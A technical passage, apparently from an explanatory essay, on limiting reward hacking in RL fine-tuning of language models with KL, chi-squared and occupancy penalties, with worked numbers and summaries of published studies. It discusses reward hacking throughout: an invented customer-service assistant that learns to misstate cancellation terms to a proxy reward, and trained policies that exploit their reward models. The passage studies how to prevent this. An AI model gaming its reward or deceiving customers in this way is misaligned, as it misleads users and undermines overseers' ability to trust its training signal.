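Cov_N is the share of the target's replies that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the target does, so a smaller number means better coverage. Suppose the firm's clone gives handovers a probability of 0.001, where the staff's rate was 0.099, and adds the difference to the probability of solving problems. Handovers are 99 times rarer in the clone, so Cov_50 is 0.099, which means the clone produces about one in ten of the staff's replies at most one-fiftieth as often as the staff did. The KL divergence of the staff's policy from the clone is 0.36 nats, but that figure doesn't show which replies the clone gets wrong.

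KL is the mean of the log ratio, and the coverage profile describes its upper tail. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/(ln N − 1), for N of at least e. In this example, the limit is 0.125 and the actual value is 0.099. The limit becomes useless for long texts, because the KL of a whole text tends to grow with its length while coverage need not. In a graph-reasoning task, they found that KL kept improving during training but coverage could get worse. Saved versions of the model chosen by a tournament designed to favour coverage produced at least one correct answer in N samples more often than those chosen for the lowest KL.

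Coverage matters for training because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned the correct derivation of a competition mathematics problem soon reached about 85% correct under reinforcement learning. The unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely sampled the full derivation and so had almost nothing to learn from. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning samples from the policy as it changes, so coverage that is good at the start may shrink during training.

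Rare replies can also be missing from the data used to train the clone. A log of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no example of a reply that the staff give once in a thousand. A clone that copied the observed frequencies would give that reply zero probability, and penalised training could not raise it. Chen and colleagues analyse the simplest version of this problem, a biased coin that never comes up heads in the sample. The fitted model then has infinite KL divergence, even though it predicts almost every toss correctly. Losing one reply in a thousand is equally minor when the clone is compared with the staff's own policy. But if the lost reply is the offer to pause the subscription, the clone has no coverage of a policy that always makes that offer. The theoretical guarantee therefore assumes that the data already contain good replies at a reasonable rate. If 10% of the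 data are good replies, the error is at most ten times the shortfall in coverage of the data. At 0.1%, the factor is 1,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful.

An imitator's immediate performance can be a poor guide to its performance after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), which used over a million hours of GPU time on mathematical reasoning, found that a high score after imitation often failed to predict a high score after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and the chance of at least one correct answer in many attempts were better predictors. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small model's score on a mathematics test fell from 23.8% to 18.4% after it imitated long worked solutions. It then learned faster under reinforcement learning than a model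 that had imitated short solutions and started with a higher score.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found held-out loss useful, but Chen and colleagues show that it can mislead. Both support drawing many samples, which seems the safer test. However, all of this work measures success on tasks where the reward is right or close to it. For the invented firm, good coverage of misstatements is a fault, and the coverage profile alone doesn't show whether a rare reply is harmful or excellent. The firm therefore has to sample the clone and measure how many samples it takes to get a reply that senior staff would be glad to see, and how many to get one that they would forbid. If reviewers read 3,000 sampled replies and find no misstatement, the firm can be 95% confident that the clone's rate is below 0.1%. With 300 replies, it could only be that confident that the rate is below 1%. These figures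 hold for customers like those in the logs, and a clone's predictions may be far less certain, or wrongly certain, with customers of a new kind.

### The ceiling set by a weak reference

Strict filtering and a small set of safe demonstrations can lead to the opposite fault, a reference that is harmless but mediocre. Suppose the firm's logs come from an inexperienced team that solves problems in 60% of its replies, hands customers over in 36.9%, offers a discount in only 3%, and misstates the terms in 0.1%, the same rate as the original staff. The average true value of its replies is 0.368.

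At β = 0.2, training raises this only to 0.370. The best result at any β is 0.375, near β = 0.3, compared with 0.493 using the original staff's logs. The result is worse because the inexperienced team's rare good actions are less frequent relative to its rare bad ones, with 30 discounts for every misstatement, compared with 300 in the original logs. Any penalty weak enough to make discounts common also allows the misstatements.

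*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues more generally that when the reference is poor and the proxy is badly wrong, no value of β, with any of the distance measures it considers, is likely to bring the policy close to the best achievable performance.

Its experiments used deliberately modest references. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the reference copied a few demonstrations by an automatic insulin controller, and in the traffic simulation it copied a few demonstrations by a model of human driving. The reference for setting pandemic restrictions imitated a mixture of real government strategies, and the one for a toy gardening task had learned to water only some of the plants. For the comparison method, which trained on the uncorrected proxy with a penalty, the experimenters chose the distance measure and the penalty's strength by looking at the true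 reward, an advantage that no real operator would have.

The paper's own method collects preferences between runs of the trained policy and runs of the reference, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. The correction mainly lowers the score of behaviour the proxy had overrated. The method matched or outperformed every alternative, including the penalised policy, in all four environments, and its policies also outperformed the references. Even a weak reference was useful in this method as a comparison for the trained policy. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, which probably makes them cleaner than human judgements would be.

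In the example, if the firm with the inexperienced team gave misstatements their true value of −1 in the reward, it could safely reduce β to 0.05, and training would then raise the true value from 0.368 to 0.541. The ceiling therefore comes from the weak reference and the faulty proxy together, and a firm can raise it by improving either.

Another option is to use a stronger model as the reference, though results so far are mixed. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but also has a reference and a β. Mistral-7B did best with its own instruction-tuned successor as the reference, and Tulu-2-7B did best with the much larger Llama-3-70B. But Tulu-2-7B did not improve with the Mistral reference. When a stronger reference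 suited the model being trained, the best β was larger, as one would expect if the reference has more worth keeping.

### Meta's AdLlama

The most detailed public account of training a model first to imitate and then to optimise a business metric comes from Meta. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that suggests variations on text an advertiser has written. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, with at most five versions per ad.

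Meta built two imitation models, both by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-tuned language model. Both learned to turn existing ads into rewrites, rather than to imitate the ads that had run on Facebook. The first model's rewrites came from the larger 70-billion-parameter version, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". The second model also learned from rewrites by human contractors, who worked from similar instructions. Jiang and colleagues used both kinds as a compromise. They report that the synthetic rewrites were more creative but more often contained invented details, while the human ones were often better but less varied.

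The reward came from a separate source, Meta's data on ads that were identical except for the body text. Meta had this data because advertisers had long been able to enter several texts for one ad. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They then trained a reward model to score texts so that the difference between two scores predicts which text is preferred. Its predictions were right for about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors must come from noise in the labels. At 2,000 views and a 3% click-through rate, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, enough to reverse many close pairs. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to predict click-through rates directly, but it was worse at ordering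 similar texts.

They then trained the second imitation model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to maximise

reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref) − α × length

The length term counteracts the model's tendency to write texts that are too long. The paper does not identify π_ref, but it would usually be the second imitation model, from which training began. It gives no values for β or α and reports no run without either penalty.

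The penalties did not prevent over-optimisation. PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the policy. The penalties may have failed partly because the reward model was trained on texts that advertisers wrote themselves, while the imitation model was trained on rewrites by Llama and contractors. A policy could therefore stay close to the imitation model and still write kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data.

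The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either the second imitation model or the trained model, called AdLlama. After adjustment for advertisers' characteristics, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (roughly 3.3% against 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 against 16.8, but did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better.

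This trial is good evidence that a firm can start from an imitation model, train it on a business metric and improve that metric in real use, but much weaker evidence about whether the imitation prior prevents reward hacking. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are what advertisers mostly want but are too rare to give a steady signal. A text that drew clicks from curious people who then bought nothing would count as a success in the trial. Advertisers also read each suggestion before using it, so they could catch misleading or foolish texts. In the invented firm's chat, such texts would go straight to the customer.

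Both groups used models that Meta considered fit for release, and the comparison between them measures the combined effect of all the later training: the reward model, PPO, both penalties and the choice of version. To isolate the effect of the penalty, Meta would have needed at least one more model, trained the same way but with β set to zero, and a measure of purchases or complaints for comparing the two.

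## Choosing how to measure distance from the reference

The usual penalty compares the two policies' probabilities for each action, takes the logarithm of their ratio, and averages it over what the new policy does. Engineers can change any of these three steps, and in the cancellation example doing so can matter more than the choice of β.

### The direction of the divergence

The usual penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), often called the *reverse* divergence. Engineers could instead penalise the *forward* divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which cloning minimises and which averages over the staff's behaviour.

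Suppose staff misstate the cancellation terms once in a thousand replies, while the assistant misstates them in half of its replies and keeps the staff's proportions in the other half. The reverse divergence is 2.8 nats and the forward divergence is 0.69. If staff had misstated the terms only once in a million replies, the reverse divergence would be 6.2 nats, but the forward divergence would still be 0.69. The misstatements affect the forward divergence only by displacing honest replies, so their rarity among staff replies hardly changes it.

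The two directions also lead to different best policies. With a forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (ν − r(y))

where ν is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. As β falls, ν approaches the highest reward, the denominator for the top-scoring reply approaches zero, and that reply can take almost any share however rare it was. At β = 0.5, misstatements make up 1.6% of replies, and the true value is 0.449, no better than the staff's. A reverse penalty with β near 0.17 allows the same 1.6% of misstatements, but the true value is 0.493. No forward penalty gets the true value above about 0.462.

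The forward penalty preserves more of what the staff did. In the same comparison, handovers make up 7.3% of replies under the forward penalty and 3.3% under the reverse penalty. A firm that cares about both kinds of departure can keep the reverse penalty and add the cloning loss to the objective, because that loss equals the forward divergence plus a constant.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

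In the invented firm, each conversation ends after one reply and the policy has no influence on who writes in, so comparing replies is enough. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on answers that a program checks, shows that with a fixed set of prompts the divergence between replies equals the divergence between whole prompt-and-reply pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for KL this equivalence holds even if each word-piece a language model writes counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of word-pieces leads to any given text. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also points out that a KL penalty bounds how much the policy changes but does not constrain the direction of the change.

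The equivalence fails in most other settings where actions affect what happens next. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which an agent usually starts in a good state and, at each step, can stay there or move to a bad state that it can never leave. The proxy reward is higher in the bad state than in the good one. Two further states, where the proxy is right, keep its overall correlation with the true reward positive. The discount factor is 0.99. At each step, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% and the new policy with probability 2%.

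The two policies' actions in the good state diverge by only 0.004 nats. But when later steps count for less, the agent spends half its time in the bad state under the reference policy and two-thirds under the new one. With a discount factor closer to 1, an even smaller change in actions has the same effect. Laidlaw and colleagues use the example to prove that penalising the average divergence between actions cannot guarantee a policy at least as good as the reference. The proof covers KL, chi-squared and other divergences in the same family, with any fixed scaling.

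The proof depends on averaging over steps. The new policy stays in the good state for about 50 steps before leaving, so the summed divergence is about 0.2 nats, which is much easier to notice than the per-step average. A penalty on the sum therefore protects more, but it also grows with repeated changes that have no consequences.

An *occupancy penalty* measures the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits every pair of situation and action (or, in a simpler version, every situation). In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, one of Laidlaw and colleagues' policies gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. The difference in actions looked minor, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty penalises the abnormal glucose levels directly. Similarly, an assistant that pressed every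 customer a little harder might look normal in any single reply, but a year later it might be dealing with different, angrier customers.

### How steeply the charge rises

The *chi-squared divergence* replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) × [π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1]

Making a reply a thousand times more common adds 6.9 to its log ratio and 999 to the term in brackets. The table gives both divergences for the policies that were optimal under a KL penalty.

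| KL penalty used in training | Misstatements | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.9% | 0.72 | 7.0 |
| β = 0.05 | 78% | 5.1 | 606 |

Between the first row and the last, KL grows about 33-fold and chi-squared about 1,500-fold. At β = 0.1, misstatements account for 6.1 of the chi-squared total of 7.0, although the assistant's behaviour changes more in its discounts, which rise from 30% to 72%. A large chi-squared is thus a fairly specific sign that the policy has made rare replies common.

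It also changes the form of the best policy. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier on each reply's reference probability grows exponentially with the reward. Under a chi-squared penalty it grows in a straight line:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, r(y) − c) / k

Here c and k are constants that depend on the strength of the penalty. A reply with a reward below c has zero probability, whereas under a KL penalty it would only become rarer.

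### Forbidding only what the reference never does

A *support constraint* is a weaker rule that lets the new policy choose freely among actions with nonzero probability under the reference and forbids all others. If the firm's staff had never misstated the terms and the clone had learned this perfectly, a support constraint would be the best choice available. The assistant could maximise the proxy by always offering discounts, and would reach a true value of 0.60.

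With one misstatement in a thousand, the same rule permits an assistant that does nothing else. Neural networks normally give every reply some probability, so for a real clone the rule forbids nothing. The firm could instead forbid replies with a reference probability below 1%. This would work for the menu of four, at the price of also blocking a rare and excellent reply such as the offer to pause a subscription. It would not work for free text, because any particular long reply has a probability far below 1%. (Quantilisers take a related approach and limit how many times more probable an action can become.)

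Support still matters for the other measures. KL and chi-squared are both infinite for a policy that does something the reference never does, and Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't limit how bad such actions could be. The guarantee that follows therefore applies only to policies that stay within the reference's support.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues connect the chi-squared divergence to their definition of reward hacking, which requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each standardised to have mean zero and variance one under the reference. Let D = P − rT, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the reference, D has mean zero and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².

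Write μ for an occupancy measure. The new policy's average of D is

E_π[D] = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref) D = Σ [√μ_ref × D] × [(μ_π − μ_ref) / √μ_ref]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the root of one sum of squares times the root of the other. The first root here is √(1 − r²) and the second is √χ². Since E_π[D] is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, rearranging gives

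true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

Both gains are relative to the reference and in units of their own standard deviations.

In the firm, r is 0.84. At β = 0.2, the proxy gain is 0.58 standard deviations and √χ² is 0.63, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29 standard deviations, or 0.032 in the original units. The actual gain is 0.042. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.018, and the actual loss is 0.017. The guaranteed and actual gains both reach zero between β = 0.11 and β = 0.105.

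The bound is this accurate at β = 0.1 because the example is close to the worst case. All of the proxy's error lies in the misstatements, where the policy also departs most from the reference. If the errors were spread over replies that the policy had hardly changed, the bound would be much looser.

Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²) and σ_proxy is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. For the firm, λ is 0.056. The best policy at that strength offers discounts in 98.7% of conversations and misstates the terms in 1.3%, which gives a true value of 0.579. The highest true value that a KL penalty achieves at any strength is 0.493. The √χ² penalty does better because its straight-line multiplier raises the odds of a misstatement relative to a discount by a factor of only about four, while moving nearly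 all of the other replies to discounts.

After the improvement, the assistant no longer solves any problems or hands any customer to a person, because both replies fall below the cut-off c. The true values in the example don't include this drawback. If some customers need to speak to a person, the firm would have to protect handovers separately.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula needs r, which the firm has to estimate by auditing. If the audit contains no misstatement, the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended λ is zero. An assistant trained with no penalty would misstate the terms every time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. But that error is measured against the true reward, not against the cancellations that the firm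 can count.

The theorem also does not guarantee an improvement. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues give a case in which some policy is better than the reference on both rewards but the bound is never positive. In such a case, a firm that follows the bound is protected from hacking but stays with the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues tighten the bound by dividing up the true reward instead of the proxy:

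true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

At β = 0.2 this guarantees 0.041, close to the actual 0.042. The new bound is never lower than the old one, but algebra shows that the two are positive in exactly the same cases. The new bound therefore improves the estimate of a gain's size, but it guarantees a gain only where the old one already did.

Their training method maximises the worst-case true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. Across five environments, they report that it achieved better worst-case returns than the earlier method, and higher average reward with less variation over a wide range of correlations. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so an engineer can see which weights would do the most damage. Both versions still need someone to supply a value of r.

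### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and language

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in settings where training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. The traffic proxy rewards average speed. The pandemic policy sets restrictions, and its proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause. The insulin proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The references were clones of modelled human driving, government pandemic strategies and an automatic insulin controller.

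For language, the reference was a model with 1.4 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and another with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

They trained five policies, with different random seeds, for each combination of penalty and strength. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best strength, and higher is better. The occupancy rows use pairs of situation and action.

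| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
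| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every penalty, at a suitable strength, avoided the disasters in the second row. Whether the policy also improved on its reference depended mainly on whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy. In the glucose simulation, penalties on actions gave no improvement, while penalties on occupancy closed over four-fifths of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Replacing KL with chi-squared made much less difference than switching from actions to occupancy. In traffic, however, the ordinary KL penalty on actions already closed about 70% of the corresponding gap.

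In the pandemic simulation, KL did better than chi-squared in two of the three comparisons. When the penalty was on actions, KL's lead was slight and neither policy differed much from the reference. The best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on how often the policy visited each situation, ignoring actions, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap. The chi-squared version reached −10.68. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on visits reached −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions, so penalising visits instead of actions does not always help. Chi-squared had its clearest success in a small gardening task, where it reached 9.17 and the best KL penalty reached 7.62.

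In the language experiments, chi-squared improved reliability more than average quality. In the median of five runs, another language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to the reference's 52.8% of the time with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. All five chi-squared runs were close to the median, but one KL run hacked its reward model and won only 12% of comparisons. Chi-squared was also less sensitive to a poor choice of strength. Its median true reward was above the reference's at five tested strengths covering a hundredfold range, while KL's was above it at only two, about a factor of three apart.

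These comparisons run each method at the strength that did best on the true reward. No operator could know that strength, so chi-squared's wider range of usable strengths matters more to a firm than the small differences in the table.

### What the estimates cost

For a single reply, a language model can compute the probabilities that either penalty needs. Occupancy measures are usually impossible to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a second neural network, called a discriminator, to estimate the ratio between two of them. In each round of training, they run both policies and train the discriminator to predict which policy produced a given situation-action pair. The discriminator's log-odds estimate the log of the occupancy ratio. The algorithm subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, then updates the policy as usual.

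To measure distance with a discriminator, a firm would need new data from running its reference policy, or logs collected under conditions that still hold. It would also need a description of each situation that includes whatever might go wrong. For example, a discriminator given only the current message could not detect a change in the mix of customers writing in.

Chi-squared estimates are also noisy, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average. Suppose the firm estimates the divergence of the β = 0.1 policy by reweighting 1,000 of the staff's replies. There is a 37% chance that none of them is a misstatement. In that case, if the other replies appear in their usual proportions, the chi-squared estimate is about 0.8 instead of the true 7.0. The KL estimate is also too low, but the error is much smaller (0.38 instead of 0.72).

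Laidlaw and colleagues had to limit the size of the discriminator's penalty because training failed with numerical errors without a limit. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. They also dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the overall divergence, which could hide the rare misconduct a firm is worried about. At β = 0.2, misstatements are 1.0% of the assistant's replies and have the largest ratios, so this trimming would remove nearly all of them from the estimate.

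### Preference data and the need for coverage

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use chi-squared divergence to address a different problem, a reward learned from too little data. They modify direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The original method treats β ln z as the model's implied reward for a reply, where z is the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference. The modified method replaces β ln z with β(z + ln z).

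A reply that has become 100 times more probable has an implied reward of 4.6β under the original formula and 104.6β under the modified one. The modified model can therefore represent a strong preference with a much smaller change in probability. The modified formula keeps the logarithm, so no reply's probability falls to exactly zero, as it can under a pure chi-squared penalty.

In theory, the modified method needs less data. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference data cover a policy by the average of π/π_ref under that policy, which equals 1 + χ². For the firm, this average is 3.3 for always offering a discount and 1,000 for always misstating the terms. The amount of data the modified method needs to compete with the discount policy scales with that policy's own average, 3.3. Standard guarantees for methods without its caution about poorly covered replies scale with the average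 for the worst-covered policy, here 1,000. *SquareχPO* (2025), which adapts the method to private and corrupted data, attributes the difference to the added linear term, which makes the model pessimistic about such replies.

Huang and colleagues also show that the remedy of adding a cloning loss to direct preference optimization gives the same guarantee only if the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition, which language models do not satisfy. This is a theoretical objection to relying on a forward penalty, in addition to the weakness in the cancellation example.

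However, the guarantee assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. It protects against errors that more data would correct. Customers who hear false terms do stay, so more data on averted cancellations would only make the model more confident in the misstatements.

### Where changing the measure did not help

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether an occupancy penalty can separate good policies from hacks. In four small grid environments, it compares a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the faulty reward and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten random seeds, it checks whether any penalty strength gives the true-reward policy a higher penalised score than both others.

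Often no penalty strength was suitable. When the policies chose actions by a soft weighting of their estimated values, a suitable strength existed for every seed in one environment and for none in the other three, with either KL or chi-squared. When they mostly took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable strength existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four environments with chi-squared, and for 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% with KL. The test is somewhat severe, because a penalised learner could settle on a fourth policy that improves on the starting one without going as far as the ideal. But it shows that the best behaviour can be as far from a safe reference as the hack is, and then neither measure can distinguish them by distance.

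*SpatialThinker* (2025) compared KL and chi-squared penalties in a model trained to reason about the positions of objects in images. The version with a small KL penalty did best overall. The chi-squared version did worse than both the KL version and one with no penalty on several tasks, especially judging depth and distance. However, both penalties had a coefficient of 0.01, and the same coefficient can be far stronger with chi-squared. The result is a good reason to retune the coefficient when switching divergences, but weak evidence about which divergence is better when tuned.

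*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports the most detailed test outside policy training. Its simulated robots start from a cloned policy and improve on it by searching. At each step, the planner draws 256 candidate plans around the clone's plan, scores them with a reward model learned from preferences, and executes the first action of their weighted average. Exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty, while linear weights with a cut-off correspond to a chi-squared penalty.

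The predicted and true gains from reweighting provably differ by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidates. If that error could vary as much as the scores, no reweighting can guarantee a gain. Otherwise, chi-squared weights of the right strength give the largest guaranteed gain.

At a fixed strength, chi-squared was not reliably better than exponential weights. On a drawer-opening task, aggressive search with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic preferences got 504 points with exponential weights and 480 with chi-squared, while the clone got 898. Chi-squared did better for a running robot (364 points, against 262 with exponential weights) and worse for a hopping one (303 against 356). When Bakshi and Bose compared plans that had moved equally far from the candidates' starting weights, the two rules had similar returns. They conclude that chi-squared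 helps here mainly by staying closer to those weights. One reason may be that the planner gives all 256 candidates equal weight at the start, so a bad plan starts with as much weight as a good one.

Setting the strength from measured errors helped more. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true return, then used the scorer's agreement with that ranking to estimate how well its scores correlated with true return. With this calibration the robot opened the drawer in all 50 runs and earned 840 points on average, still below the clone's 898. Only the hopping robot did better than its clone. When the scorer was trained on 300 human preferences, the calibration correctly indicated that the planner should not search at all.

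Ordinary accuracy tests would not have given that warning. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic preferences ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true return across the planner's candidates was only 0.07. Results also depended on who ranked the calibration pairs. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the person whose preferences had trained the scorer ranked them, and in all 10 when the other author did. Correcting for the many pairs that the first person had called ties also raised the count to 10.

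## Choosing how strong the penalty should be

Bakshi and Bose could calibrate their planner because they could compute the true return of any plan in a simulator. A firm has no such simulator for its customers' trust, and no formula gives the right β for a particular business, so its engineers have to try several values and examine what the resulting policies do.

### Finding the peak by experiment

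The engineers train one policy at each of several penalty strengths, starting from the same model and using the same proxy reward, and save copies during each run. They score every copy's replies to the same held-out situations with a measure not used in training, and plot its average score against its KL divergence from the reference. If the proxy is imperfect, the score typically rises, flattens and then falls as the divergence grows, and the engineers choose a copy at the peak or slightly before it.

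Engineers can use the spread of the rewards to choose a starting β. For small departures from the reference, the best policy has a KL of about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. To move the policy by K nats, they can therefore start near β = σ/√(2K). For the invented subscription firm and a target of 0.2 nats, this gives 0.16, while the exact answer is 0.18. They can then try values two or three times larger and smaller in further runs. A β copied from someone else's recipe is a poor guide because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. If a firm multiplies all its rewards by ten, it needs a β ten times larger to get the same policy.

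*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used a sweep of this kind to compare a new algorithm with PPO. It varied the penalty coefficient, plotted reward-model score on held-out prompts against KL, and found nearly the same curve for both algorithms. Such a plot can reveal over-optimisation only if the policy is scored with something other than the reward it was trained to maximise.

Lambert describes a simple way to get a different scorer. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test catches errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it misses errors that both halves share, such as a high score for misstated terms. The invented firm can catch those only with either reviewers who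 compare replies with the actual terms or later records of refunds and complaints.

In the cancellation example, the policies for β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 differ by 0.06 in true value. The reviewers would have to value about 480 conversations from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. When they compare many saved copies, the highest score will usually be a little too high by chance, so they should score that copy again on fresh conversations. Repeating the chosen run with another random seed is also worthwhile, because one of Laidlaw and colleagues' five KL-penalised language runs hacked its reward model at a penalty strength that suited the other four.

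### The gold reward model

Human ratings are too expensive for measuring these curves finely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters and picked the better reply in each pair. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model's replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model had produced the labels, its score counted as true quality.

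They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the reference policy unchanged, draws n replies from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL and rewards measured from the starting policy's average, the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

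Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how soon the proxy's errors offset that improvement. This β is different from the penalty weight, which was zero in all but one set of runs.

Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, but it also correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They doubt that the reinforcement-learning curve holds very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.

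Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1). If we measure KL and reward relative to the peak, the coefficients cancel, and each method has a single curve:

| KL relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
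| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A policy thus loses 5% to 9% of the gain if it stops at half the best KL, and 8% to 17% if it goes to twice the best KL. A firm unsure where its peak lies should err towards the stronger penalty. However, these smooth curves average over many prompts and kinds of error. In the cancellation example, where a single rare reply causes all the damage, the whole gain disappears by the time KL reaches about three times its value at the peak.

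### Better reward models and more data

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before the gold reward began to fall. With the amount of data held constant, Gao and colleagues could fit their reinforcement learning results with the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. The gold reward therefore peaked higher and at a greater distance from the reference.

More data also improved the reward models, though the study found no simple law for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved them substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

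"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner, contrary to what the researchers expected. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but the true reward of both policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence from their starting points. This suggests that the safe distance depends more on the reward model than on the policy, although the paper tested only two policy sizes.

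*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the missing law for data. In its model, the true rewards of the possible replies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The policy chooses a reply using M pairwise comparisons, and its KL from a reference that has no information about the rewards can be at most K.

Two limits apply to the gain. By a standard inequality about entropy, a policy K nats from such a reference can gain at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root in Gao and colleagues' early gains. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better, on average, than the best compared reply that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of all replies suits a given prompt, the two limits together are

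gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the data can't support any further gain. Doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.69 nats to the useful budget. Doubling the maximum gain requires a logarithm four times as large, so 1 + 2pM would have to rise from 100 to 100 million, for example.

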